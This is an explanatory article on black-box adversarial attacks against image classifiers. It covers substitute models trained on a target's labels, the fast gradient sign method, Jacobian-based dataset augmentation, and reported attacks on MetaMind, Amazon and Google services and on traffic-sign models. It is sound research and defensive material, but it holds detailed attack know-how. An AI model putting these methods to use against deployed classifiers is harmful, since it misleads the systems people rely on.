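# Substitute models for adversarial attacks on image classifiers, and how they differ from copies of the model

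## Classifiers, decision boundaries and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of a class, such as a digit from 0 to 9 or a type of traffic sign. Small, deliberate changes to a picture can make the classifier return the wrong class while a person still sees the right one. Anyone who has the classifier's internal numbers can compute those changes in moments. Most outsiders do not have them, because companies tend to sell classifiers as a service in which customers send pictures and get labels back while the classifier stays on the company's machines.

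In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained a second classifier on the labels returned by the one they were attacking. They used the second classifier to compute misleading pictures, then sent these to the first, which misclassified most of them. The classifier under attack is called the target model (or "oracle" or "victim" in some papers), and the second classifier, which exists only to produce misleading pictures, is called a substitute model.

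Other attackers train a second classifier on the target's labels because they want a model that does the same job without the fee. Such a model is a copy. Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2021) made one in *Copycat CNN* using about three million ordinary photographs. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) gave two reasons to keep a model secret. It may be a business advantage, and a thief may use it to find inputs that mislead the original. Training a copy and training a substitute share most of their steps, so distinguishing them takes some care.

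### From pixels to a label

A computer represents a picture as a list of numbers. An image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used in much of this research, has 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. A classifier is a function F that turns such a list x into a shorter list, with one number per class. These numbers are never negative and add up to 1, so people read them as probabilities. A neural network first computes an unrestricted score for each class, then applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019, *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*).

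The function has adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to lower a loss, which is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The usual loss for one image is the negative logarithm of that probability.

The hard label is the class with the largest probability, reported without that probability. Pictures that score 0.51 and 0.99 for "stop sign" get the same hard label. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two most probable classes tie and the hard label changes from one to the other.

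A classifier small enough to work by hand makes this concrete. Let a picture have three pixels, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and let there be two classes, A and B. The model computes one score,

z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃,

and gives class A the probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and class B the remainder. The hard label is A when z is positive and B when z is negative. The decision boundary is therefore the flat plane 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ = 0, which cuts the cube of all possible three-pixel pictures in two. Take the picture x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) and suppose that A is its correct class. Its score is 0.5, the probability of A is 0.62, and the hard label is right. Deep networks have many boundaries, and curved ones, but the vocabulary is the same.

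### The fast gradient sign method

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it while a person still sees the right class. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the cheapest well-known recipe for making one, the fast gradient sign method. In the notation of Papernot and colleagues it reads

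x* = x + ε·sgn(∇ₓ c(F, x, y)).

Here x is the original picture, x* the altered one, F the model and y the correct class. The cost c(F, x, y), which training lowers, measures how wrong the model is. The gradient ∇ₓ c has one slope per pixel, which is how fast the cost rises as that pixel gets brighter. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each slope, +1 or −1 (or 0 if the slope is zero). Every pixel with a nonzero slope therefore gets brighter or darker by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the cost. Unlike training, which changes the weights to lower the cost, the attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise it.

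For the three-pixel picture, the slopes are about −0.76, +1.13 and −0.38, and their signs are −1, +1 and −1. With ε = 0.1, the altered picture is x* = (0.5, 0.5, 0.4). Its score is 1.0 − 1.5 + 0.4 = −0.1, so the probability of A falls to 0.475 and the hard label changes to B.

The label changed because of the direction in which each pixel moved. Moving each of the three pixels up or down by 0.1 gives eight possible patterns, and seven of them leave the label at A. Brightening all three pixels, for example, leaves the score at exactly 0.5. An MNIST digit has 2⁷⁸⁴ such patterns, too many to find the right one by guessing. Random noise does little better because, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, noise with an average of zero has, on average, no effect on a weighted sum.

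They also explain why the change can be so small. The attack shifts the score by ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights, which is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 in the toy case. For n pixels with weights of average size m the shift is εmn. It grows with the number of pixels while no single pixel moves by more than ε. If the toy classifier had 784 pixels and the same average weight of 2, an ε below 0.0004 would produce the same shift of 0.6, and that is about a tenth of the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. (This assumes that the picture starts no further from the boundary, which real pictures may well do.)

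For a logistic regression like the toy model, the method is exact, meaning that no other change that keeps every pixel within ε raises the cost more. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the ordinary digits and 99% of those altered with ε = 0.25. A change of that size is visible, but MNIST pixels are close to either full ink or none, and people still read the digits easily. For deep networks the method is only approximate, because it assumes the cost changes in a straight line from the original picture, but it still works. One type of deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits at the same ε, and an ε of 0.007 was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a large network of the time, gave a photograph. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes stronger versions that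 take many small steps instead of one large one and compute a fresh gradient at each step.

### Why a black box is an obstacle

To compute the gradient, an attacker works backwards through the model's layers, which requires the architecture and every weight. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box when the attacker has little or no knowledge of it but may also be able to send inputs and read outputs. Kurakin and colleagues distinguish black boxes that an attacker can probe from those that an attacker cannot. Substitute models, in Papernot and colleagues' sense, are used against black boxes that the attacker can probe.

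The severity of the obstacle depends on what the model returns. Suppose the three-pixel model returns probabilities. The attacker brightens the first pixel by 0.01, sees the probability of A rise from 0.6225 to 0.6271, and concludes that the slope there is about 0.47. A second and third probe give the other slopes, and the attack proceeds as before. This takes one query per pixel value, so 784 for one step on an MNIST digit and 3,072 for a 32-by-32 colour picture, though later methods need far fewer. If the model returns only hard labels, the same change gives "A" before and "A" after. The hard label is flat almost everywhere, so the attacker has no slope to measure, and a small probe gives the attacker information only at the decision boundary.

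In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them partly by what the service returns. Some of the label-only attacks search along the decision boundary, one picture at a time. An attacker can instead train a substitute model and compute its gradient without querying the service. Training the substitute requires a batch of queries at the start, but each new adversarial example then takes little extra work, whereas a direct search needs new queries for every picture. Kurakin and colleagues therefore expect direct search to work better when the attacker wants only a few examples.

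Substitute attacks rely on transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples for one model to work on another. If the examples transfer well enough, an attacker can build the attack without querying the target at all. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies this case, and uses "surrogate" for any model whose parameters the attacker can read. In the narrower sense, a substitute is a model trained on labels obtained from the target. In the original work, Papernot and colleagues assumed access only to hard labels, and they discarded the probabilities that Amazon's service returned. NIST mistakenly describes their queries as score-based.

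### Five sources of images

An attacker who trains a second model has to send images to the target. These can range from images very close to the target's training data to images unrelated to it. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and sorts the attackers' data into four kinds. Splitting the "original" kind in two, which makes five, is more useful for understanding what a substitute needs, because it covers two cases that differ a good deal in practice.

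| Source, nearest first | Example for a classifier of handwritten digits | Kind in Oliynyk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own training set | The MNIST training images | Original |
| Held-out images of the same dataset | 150 images from the MNIST test set | Original |
| Images of the same task, collected elsewhere | 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad | Problem-domain |
| Unrelated natural images | Photographs of animals, furniture and street scenes | Non-problem-domain |
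| Noise | Random pixel values | Data-free |

The test images and the trackpad digits are real cases. Papernot and colleagues used each set as seed images, the small first set from which they grew a substitute's training data. The top three rows are in-domain images, the kind that the target was built to classify, while unrelated natural images are out-of-domain.

The borders between these categories of data are less clear than they look in a table, because researchers define them differently. Some use "original" only for the exact training images. Oliynyk and colleagues extend it to anything from the same dataset, reasoning that the distribution is nearly the same, and Suya and colleagues also group the two, under "complete overlap". Correia-Silva and colleagues divide the data by what an attacker could plausibly get. They keep a confidential set for training the target and a separate problem-domain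 set that shares no images with it. This division is more realistic, because an outside attacker who wants images of digits can write some but can't draw held-out samples from a company's private collection.

A large collection of supposedly unrelated photographs may contain some that belong to the target's task, and authors differ on whether to remove them. The term "data-free" is even less precise. Some authors use it to mean that the attack involves no real images at all. Others mean only that the second model never trains on one, so the attack may still use an image generator trained on real photographs. "Synthetic" can also mislead. Papernot and colleagues call their training inputs synthetic, but they made them by altering real digits step by step, so the images are very different from noise.

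### Three scores for a second model

Once the attacker has a second model, there are three common ways to grade it.

- Task accuracy is the share of test images that the second model classifies correctly.
- Agreement, or fidelity, is the share of inputs on which the second model and the target give the same label, right or wrong.
- Transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples computed on the second model that the target misclassifies.

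Papers define transfer rate differently, whereas task accuracy and agreement mean the same thing in every paper, provided that the test images are the same. Papernot and colleagues count every altered image they crafted, whether or not it changed the substitute's label. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) counts only the images that the substitute misclassifies. Suppose an attacker crafts 100 images and the substitute misclassifies 80 of them. If the target misclassifies 60 of those 80 and 4 of the other 20, the transfer rate is 64% by the first definition and 75% by the second.

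The size of the change matters even more, since larger changes transfer more easily. Among twelve papers that Oliynyk and colleagues compared, the largest permitted change per pixel, ε, ranged from 0.01 to 0.9. Readers can therefore learn very little from a transfer rate reported without ε, and hardly more from ranking attacks by transfer rate across papers.

### Two claims about substitutes and copies

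Correia-Silva and colleagues named two differences between their copying attack and the work of Papernot and colleagues. They wrote that the substitute requires images from the problem domain, and that Papernot and colleagues aimed at the target's boundaries to create adversarial examples, "not copying the model itself". Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) had already made the second point in *Copycat CNN*, an earlier paper under the same main title, which described the substitute as approximating boundaries "just to craft adversarial examples".

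Papernot and colleagues' account of their method supports the distinction between substitute models and copies. They say they designed their method of generating training images to approximate the target's decision boundaries with few queries, not to maximise accuracy. *D-ADD* (2025), a proposed defence against model stealing, still separates "adversarial-oriented" attacks from the cloning of a model's function. But Jagielski and colleagues list the substitute method as a form of model extraction whose goal is agreement with the target, which makes it one kind of copying.

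The first of the two claims to test is that the substitute method needs in-domain images. This could mean only that the published procedure starts from them, or, far more strongly, that no attack of this type succeeds without them.

The second claim is that the method copies the target's boundaries but not the target itself. This seems to conflict with the definitions, because the boundaries, together with the class on each side of them, determine the hard label of every possible image. A second model with all the same boundaries would return the target's label every time, which seems to be all that someone who needs only hard labels could want from a copy. For the claim to be true, a substitute must reproduce only some of the boundaries, or reproduce them roughly, and still produce adversarial examples that work.

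## How a substitute model is trained and used

An attacker with unlimited queries could send the target every possible image and record the answers, which would amount to a copy. For a 28-by-28 picture with 256 shades of grey, the list would need 256⁷⁸⁴ entries. A real attacker can send perhaps a few thousand images, so must choose them well. In the method that Papernot and colleagues posted in 2016 and published in 2017, the attacker uses the partly trained substitute to decide which images to send next. Oliynyk and colleagues credit them as the first to show that an attacker can steal a model and then craft adversarial examples on the stolen version.

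### The training loop

The procedure has five steps, and the attacker repeats the last three.

1. Collect a small set of seed images, for instance ten pictures of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture for the substitute. Knowing that the target takes images and returns classes is enough to pick a convolutional network, the standard design for pictures, which slides small filters across the image.
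3. Send every image that has no label yet to the target and record the hard label.
4. Train the substitute from scratch on all the labelled images.
5. Make one altered version of every image in the set, which doubles the set, and go back to step 3.

After three to six rounds, the attacker trains the substitute one last time, stops querying, and can then use any method that needs a model's gradient. The main experiments used the fast gradient sign method. Papernot and colleagues also tried their earlier method, which changes a few pixels by a lot. It picks the pixels that most raise the probability of a chosen wrong class while lowering the others. Brightening 7% of the pixels to the maximum gave an average transfer rate of 15%, and brightening 29% gave 56%. For the same total amount of change, the two methods did about equally well.

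Papernot and colleagues concluded that the substitute's architecture has little effect on transfer, but their results support this only among convolutional networks. Against a digit classifier that they trained themselves, with ε = 0.4, five convolutional substitutes of various designs had transfer rates between 61% and 66%. Three substitutes without convolutional layers had rates between 43% and 54%, and one with exactly the target's architecture reached 76%. An attacker who correctly guesses the general type of network therefore gets most of the benefit of knowing its exact architecture.

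### What the augmentation rule does

Step 5 is the original part of the method. Papernot and colleagues call it Jacobian-based dataset augmentation and write it as

S(ρ+1) = {x + λ·sgn(J_F[Õ(x)]) : x ∈ S(ρ)} ∪ S(ρ).

S(ρ) is the set of images in round ρ, and Õ(x) is the hard label the target gave image x. J_F is the Jacobian of the substitute F. It has one row per class and one column per pixel, and each entry is the rate at which the substitute's probability for that class rises as that pixel gets brighter. The square brackets select the row for the target's label. As in the fast gradient sign method, every pixel with a nonzero entry in that row changes by the same amount, λ, which was 0.1 in most experiments. The union with S(ρ) keeps the old images in the set.

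The rule calls for more labelled examples in the directions where a model's output changes quickly, because the output is hardest to determine there. Other researchers usually describe the rule more specifically, as a way of probing towards the decision boundary. Juuti and colleagues write that the new images step "closer and closer" to the substitute's decision boundaries. They replace the slopes of the probability with the slopes of the loss and note that this makes the rule identical to the fast gradient sign method. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, and Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, also write the rule in terms of the loss.

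Replacing the slopes of the probability of the image's label with the slopes of the loss reverses the direction of the step, because the loss rises exactly when that probability falls. The original formula adds a step that raises the probability of the label the image already has. Where the substitute and the target agree on the label, this step leads away from the boundary.

The three-pixel classifier with the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ shows the difference. Suppose it is the substitute and the target labels the picture (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) as A. The slopes of A's probability have signs +1, −1 and +1, so the original rule gives (0.7, 0.3, 0.6). This raises the score from 0.5 to 1.1 and the probability of A from 0.62 to 0.75. The loss version gives the earlier adversarial example, (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), which is just across the boundary.

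Repeating the step makes the two versions diverge further. Under the original rule, as long as the target keeps labelling the picture A, each step moves it outwards until it reaches (1, 0, 1) after five steps, where it cannot move further because every pixel is at the end of its range. Under the loss version, if the target labels the second picture B, the next step raises the loss for B and returns the picture to (0.6, 0.4, 0.5), which the attacker has already labelled. Juuti and colleagues saw a similar problem on toy data with two-dimensional inputs. When the substitute changed little between rounds, the new points began to overlap with old ones and gave the attacker no new information.

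Papernot and colleagues probably ran the rule as they wrote it. They report that after a few rounds the new images leave the permitted range of pixel values and have to be clipped, which is expected if the images keep moving outwards and less likely if they move back and forth around a boundary. A tutorial script for the attack, cleverhans-lab's *mnist_blackbox.py*, also takes the slopes of the substitute's predictions rather than its loss. A follow-up paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016), provides some evidence against this reading. It keeps the plus sign for neural networks but uses a minus sign in the corresponding rule for another type of model, explaining that the aim there is to find images near the boundary. It presents the two rules as analogous, so one of the signs may be a mistake.

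A step away from the boundary can still be useful. A substitute trained on 100 digits has learned only roughly what distinguishes a 7 from other digits, so changing a picture to raise the substitute's score for 7 produces an odd image. If the target no longer classifies that image as a 7, the attacker has found an error in the substitute to correct. However, because the original rule steps away from the boundary, the common description of the method as a search for the target's boundaries fits the rewritten rule better.

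Juuti and colleagues measured how much the gradient contributes to the rewritten rule. They trained substitutes for a digit classifier with 102,400 queries, using better training settings than the original attack. When they used the loss gradient to create the new images, 77% of the adversarial examples transferred, compared with 27% when they randomly shifted the brightness of the whole picture up or down. The substitute's agreement with the target on ordinary digits fell much less, from 96% to 89%.

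### Alternating steps and fewer queries

Papernot and colleagues added two refinements. The first reverses the direction of the step every few rounds. The fixed λ becomes

λ(ρ) = λ·(−1)^⌊ρ/τ⌋,

where ⌊ρ/τ⌋ is ρ divided by τ, rounded down. With τ = 3, the step is positive in rounds 0, 1 and 2, negative in rounds 3, 4 and 5, and so on. After ten rounds against a deep network trained on MNIST, this raised the substitute's agreement with the target from 78.01% to 89.28%.

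They suggest that alternating helps because it brings images back from the edge of the permitted range. Another possible explanation, based on the sign of the formula, is that the negative rounds are the ones that step towards the boundary. The negative rounds also add most of the images. Starting from 100 seeds, the three positive rounds add 700 images and the three negative rounds that follow add 5,600. Later replications that used the loss gradient throughout reached even higher agreement on MNIST, 95.1% for Juuti and colleagues and 96.1% for Moshruba and Parsa, as one would expect if steps towards the boundary are more useful. But the replications also used different targets and seeds, so the comparison is only suggestive. Testing both signs with everything else held fixed would settle the question.

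The other refinement addresses the number of queries. The attacker keeps every label, so each image needs only one query, and the total number of queries equals the size of the final set. Since the set doubles each round, n seeds and ρ rounds require n·2^ρ queries. With 100 seeds, six rounds require 100 × 64 = 6,400 queries, which is manageable. Ten rounds require 102,400, more than the 60,000 images in the MNIST training set.

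To stop the doubling, Papernot and colleagues used reservoir sampling, a standard way to draw a fixed number of items from a list of any length so that every item has the same chance. The first σ rounds proceed as usual. In each later round the attacker draws κ images from the current set and alters only those. The total is then

n·2^σ + κ·(ρ − σ).

With σ = 3 and κ = 400, the first three rounds bring 100 seeds to 800 images, and each further round adds 400. Ten rounds take 100·2³ + 400·7 = 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. Agreement with the deep network fell from 89.28% to 82.90%, but this is still above the 78.01% of the unrefined method, which uses far more queries.

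Juuti and colleagues improved the attack further by moving each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class, which reduces the overlap between new images, and by searching systematically for good training settings, where the original attack used a rule of thumb. At 102,400 queries, these changes raised the transfer rate on MNIST from 56.2% to 87.7%. Much of the original method's weakness therefore came from how it trained the substitute, a step that uses no queries.

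### The attacks on MetaMind and on traffic signs

The best-known experiment was against MetaMind, a company that trained deep networks for its customers. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits, and 36 hours later MetaMind gave them access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They never saw its architecture, weights or training procedure, and it returned only hard labels. They used none of the uploaded training data in the attack. Their seeds were 150 images from the MNIST test set.

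"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" describes two substitutes for a classifier hosted by MetaMind. The first started from 150 seed images. After six rounds of training with λ = 0.1, the researchers used it to alter all 10,000 test images with the fast gradient sign method, and at ε = 0.3 MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of them. With a second substitute, which started from 100 digits the researchers had drawn themselves, the rate was 78.72%. The paper reports 6,400 queries, but that number fits only the second substitute. The training set doubles each round, so 150 seeds lead to 9,600.

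As ε grew, MetaMind's classifier labelled most of the altered digits as 4s or 8s, and at ε = 0.25 it labelled 89% of the altered 3s as 8s. This is a problem for an attacker who wants a particular wrong label rather than any error. Juuti and colleagues tested both goals in their replication. With the fast gradient sign method, the target mislabelled 24.4% of the altered digits, but only 8.3% got the label the attacker had chosen.

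For the second experiment, Papernot and colleagues trained their own target on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which contains photographs of 43 types of sign. They shrank the photographs to 32 by 32 pixels, which left about four times as many pixel values as in MNIST digits, so they used 500 or 1,000 seeds. Three substitutes gave transfer rates between 64.24% and 69.03% at ε = 0.3. Each substitute misclassified at least 98.98% of the same images, so roughly a third of the examples that worked on the substitute failed on the target.

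This attack required many queries. Six doublings turn 500 seeds into 32,000 images and 1,000 seeds into 64,000, while the target itself was trained on 35,000. The attacker still saves some work, since the target supplies the labels and the attacker only has to find the seeds. But an operator would be more likely to notice 64,000 queries than 800.

Juuti and colleagues also objected that Papernot and colleagues did not keep the signs in the seeds separate from those in the test images. The benchmark contains runs of up to 30 photographs of the same physical sign, taken from different distances, so some test images may have been near-duplicates of seeds. When Juuti and colleagues separated the signs and used their own training settings, every adversarial example they made still transferred, so any duplicates probably do not explain the original result.

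### Amazon, Google and other types of model

The target can be any model that returns a class, such as a decision tree, because the attacker needs only its labels, not its gradient. But the attacker must be able to compute the substitute's gradient. Papernot and colleagues tried logistic regression as a substitute alongside deep networks because it meets this requirement and trains much faster.

They attacked two commercial services, Amazon Machine Learning and Google's Cloud Prediction API, which had each trained a classifier on MNIST for them. They started from 100 seeds and again altered the 10,000 test images with ε = 0.3. The percentages are the share of altered images each service misclassified.

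| Queries | Rounds | Amazon, deep substitute | Amazon, logistic substitute | Google, deep substitute | Google, logistic substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 3 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 | 6, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 6 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The usually quoted figures, 96.19% and 88.94%, come from logistic substitutes with only 800 queries. Compared with the unrefined attack at 6,400 queries, the refinements improved the logistic substitute's result against Google by almost six percentage points and worsened the deep substitute's by about the same amount.

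The Amazon result is less surprising given that the service used logistic regression, which is unusually easy to mislead. Papernot and colleagues found the model type in Amazon's documentation. In the follow-up paper, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow trained five logistic regressions on separate sets of 10,000 digits, with no queries between them. At ε = 0.3, more than 94% of the adversarial examples for one also worked on any other. For deep networks the figure could be as low as 49%. The queries to Amazon thus added little to the transfer rate beyond what two separately trained logistic regressions would have had, but they saved the attacker from collecting and labeling thousands of digits. Google never disclosed what kind of model it used.

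The follow-up paper tested how well substitutes imitate different types of target. With both refinements, a deep substitute matched 77% to 83% of the labels of a deep network, a logistic regression, a support vector machine (which separates classes with flat boundaries placed as far as possible from the training examples) and a nearest-neighbour classifier (which assigns the label of the most similar training image). It matched only 49% of the labels of a decision tree, whose output changes abruptly when a pixel crosses a threshold. When the substitute was a support vector machine, it matched only about 12% of the labels of a deep network or a logistic regression, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

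### How much the success rates mean

The transfer rates Papernot and colleagues report include images that the target would have misclassified without any attack. Amazon's classifier was 92.17% accurate on unaltered digits and Google's was about 92% accurate. Both figures are low for MNIST, where Juuti and colleagues' targets averaged 98%.

The correction is small. In the worst case, every image that the target originally misclassified was still misclassified after the attack. The attack would then have caused errors on 95.9% of the images that Amazon's model had classified correctly (96.19 − 7.83 = 88.36 percentage points, out of 92.17). The same calculation gives at least 83.4% for MetaMind and 88.0% for Google. Moshruba and Parsa avoid the issue by counting an example as successful only if it changes the target's label.

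The size of the change matters far more. A shift of 0.3 in a pixel that runs from 0 to 1 is about 77 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. For colour photographs, researchers commonly allow 8 steps (8/255), about a tenth as much. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) describes 16/255 as the common setting for transfer attacks, says that even this can overestimate how well examples transfer, and uses 4/255 for its main tests. Digits stay readable at ε = 0.3 because they have high contrast, which photographs with many intermediate tones lack.

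Smaller changes to the images would have given much lower transfer rates. On the digit classifier that Papernot and colleagues trained themselves, the rate was 85.22% at ε = 0.5 and 22.35% at ε = 0.25. Juuti and colleagues found almost the same rate, 24.4%, with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 64/255, or about 0.25. Random noise of the same size made the classifier misread 7.5% of the digits, so the substitute's gradient helped, but by less than one would expect from the headline figures. Taking many small steps on the same substitutes raised the rate to 57.4%, so the original attack was limited partly by its simple method of computing adversarial examples.

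The traffic-sign figures are harder to convert to this scale because Papernot and colleagues rescaled those images by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If they applied ε after the rescaling, 0.3 means 0.3 standard deviations. If the standard deviation were a quarter of the brightness range, for example, that would be about 19/255, much closer to modern practice than the digit experiments.

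All of these images were also small and simple. Kariyappa and colleagues found that the method worked well on MNIST but produced models with only 0.13 times the target's accuracy on traffic signs and 0.18 times on photographs of house numbers. Moshruba and Parsa report that it was ineffective on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Both groups judged the second model mainly as a copy, and a poor copy can still produce examples that transfer. Even so, a hundred seeds and small steps around them seem to cover too little of what a classifier of photographs like these has learned.

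### Training substitutes by query in 2026

Researchers still run the original procedure, mostly as a baseline. Moshruba and Parsa used it with 100 seeds, ten rounds and 102,400 queries against spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. Their targets turned each pixel's brightness into random pulses, so the same image could get different labels each time it was sent. Across four attacks and three datasets, adversarial examples meant to cause a chosen wrong label transferred to these targets 54% less often than to ordinary networks, a difference the researchers attribute mostly to the randomness. On MNIST, sending each image five times and keeping the most frequent label brought the transfer rate for chosen labels back to the level seen against the ordinary network, even though the same query budget then covered only 20,480 distinct images. The substitute's agreement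 with its target on the MNIST test digits was still about six percentage points lower for the spiking network than for the ordinary one (90.3% against 96.1% in the basic attack). The spiking network gave each of those digits the same label almost every time, so random answers to them cannot explain the gap.

In a newer approach, *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) train a separate substitute for each picture they want to alter, so it only has to imitate the target near that picture. From 10,000 random images, they select the 300 or so closest to the picture, have the target label them, and train a small network on these labeled images. They then attack this network and send the altered picture to the target. If the target still gives the right answer, they add the altered picture to the training set with that answer, shrink the region they search, and train again.

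They tested this on 100 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, that the target had classified correctly. The targets were a ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network, and a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. With hard labels alone, the attack succeeded on every picture, using about 488 queries for each. The largest change to any pixel averaged 0.153 for the ResNet-50 and 0.165 for the vision transformer, or about 39/255 and 42/255. This is roughly half of what Papernot and colleagues allowed on digits, but still well above 8/255.

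This requires separate queries for every picture, so it loses the original method's main advantage. At 488 queries each, the total passes 6,400 by the fourteenth picture. But the attacker knows for certain when a picture works, because the target has already misclassified it.

Chistyakova and Pautov also prove that their attack must succeed within a fixed number of rounds, but the proof relies heavily on the assumption that the attacker can always find an adversarial example for the substitute. After each failure, the substitute has learned the right label for the failed picture, and the attacker searches a smaller region around it. Because the substitute's output can change only so fast, the region eventually becomes too small to contain an adversarial example for the substitute. In practice, the attack could therefore get stuck, though it did not in the ImageNet tests.

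Some evidence also comes from deployed software. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks on models that run on phones, describes one in which the attackers recorded inputs and outputs inside ten real applications and trained substitutes on them. The attack's average success rate was 66.60%.

Many attackers now skip the queries, though, as in *Defense That Attacks*. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* describes a common setting in which a standard ResNet-50 is the only source of adversarial examples. Such attacks can work only if the substitute and the target tend to make the same mistakes even though neither was trained on the other's labels.

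## Why adversarial examples carry over from one model to another

Two models can make the same mistakes without sharing any weights. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) shows this with a pair of networks that return the same output for every input but represent it differently internally. Any altered image that misleads one also misleads the other, but an attack on one network's internal values typically fails on the other. A substitute therefore has to respond to pixel changes in a similar way to the target, but its internal representations can differ. For a linear target, one can calculate how similar the responses must be.

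### How much a substitute has to get right

Take a target that multiplies each pixel xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and returns class A when the total is positive. The attacker does not know these weights, but has a substitute with weights v, and tries to push the score down by subtracting ε·sgn(v) from the picture. Each pixel where the two weights have the same sign lowers the target's score by ε|wᵢ|. Each pixel where they differ raises it by as much. Write ‖w‖₁ for the sum of the sizes of the target's weights, and a for the share of that sum that belongs to pixels with matching signs. The target's score then falls by

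ε·‖w‖₁·a − ε·‖w‖₁·(1 − a) = ε·‖w‖₁·(2a − 1).

With a = 1 the attack is as good as one by someone who knows the weights. With a = 0.5 it does nothing.

Because the share is weighted, an attack can fail even when the substitute has most of the signs right. The earlier three-pixel classifier has the weights 2, −3 and 1, and gives its example picture a score of 0.5. If the substitute has the wrong sign only for the third pixel, a is 5/6 and the attack needs an ε above 0.125, compared with 0.083 for an attacker who knows the weights. If the substitute has the wrong sign only for the second pixel, a is 3/6 and no ε will change the label.

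For example, suppose an image has 784 pixels, each with a weight of size 0.01, and its score starts 0.5 above the boundary. Then ‖w‖₁ is 7.84. At ε = 0.1 the score can fall by at most 0.784, so a must exceed about 0.82, and the signs must match on at least 643 pixels. At ε = 0.3 a must exceed only about 0.61, or 476 pixels. A rough substitute can therefore suffice if the perturbation is large, but it must still have learned something, since random signs would match on 476 or more pixels only about once in a billion tries. At 8/255, the usual limit for colour photographs, even a perturbation based on the target's own weights would not move this image across the boundary.

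Real networks are not linear, so their gradients change with the image and the formula is only approximate. But it fits the sharp rise in transfer rate that Papernot and colleagues saw on their own digit classifier when they doubled ε.

### The sign-matrix test

In an appendix, Papernot and colleagues checked whether their substitutes really shared signs with the target. For each digit they computed the sign of the cost's slope at every pixel, once on the substitute and once on the target. For each pixel they then worked out how often the sign was positive on the substitute (p), on the target (q) and on both at once (r). If the two models' signs were unrelated, r would be close to p times q. The test adds up the squared gaps over all pixels, with N for the number of digits:

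χ² = Σ (rN − pqN)² / (pqN).

Random sign matrices scored 596, and the substitutes scored between 61,403 and 88,813. Chance cannot produce such a difference.

A high score does not by itself show that attacks will carry over. Because the gap is squared, a substitute whose signs were usually the opposite of the target's would also score high, but its attacks would make the target more confident in the right answer. The score also grows with N, so with enough digit images even a weak relation scores high. Suppose N was 10,000, the size of the MNIST test set, that positive and negative signs were equally common, and that the relation was equally strong at every pixel. The scores would then correspond to signs that matched only about 59% to 61% of the time. That match rate is roughly what the 784-pixel example needs at ε = 0.3, but far too low at ε = 0.1.

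Maps of the matching signs show that signs matched more often in the middle of the picture, where the ink is, and that this pattern became stronger as the substitute went through more rounds of training. Within each class, signs matched on the pixels that matter for recognising that digit. These pixels probably have the most weight, in which case a is higher than the plain share of matching pixels. Papernot and colleagues concluded only that such correlations "could explain" transfer, and left a formal treatment to later work.

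### Boundaries that lie close together

An adversarial example transfers when it lies beyond the decision boundaries of both the substitute and the target. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) offers a proof that transfer depends on nothing else, though this is nearly true by definition. Researchers still don't know why separately trained models should have boundaries near each other.

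In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how close the decision boundaries of different models are. They moved from each MNIST test digit in a straight line until a model's label changed, then compared the distances for different models. They used Euclidean distance, so changing every pixel by about 0.18 gives a perturbation of length 5. In the direction of an adversarial example, one network's boundary was 1.64 from the digit on average, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. A perturbation of length 5 goes well past both. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were also close in directions unrelated to attacks, such as the line from a digit to the nearest digit of another class.

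Going well past the boundary also gives the attacker more directions to choose from. Tramèr and colleagues prove that if a perturbation needs only a fraction α of the increase in loss that the best direction would give, about 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions will each work, up to the number of pixels. That is four directions if α is a half and 25 if it is a fifth. On a fully connected network, they found an average of 44.28 such directions per digit, of which 24.87 also misled a second, deeper network. Random mixtures of the directions misled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%.

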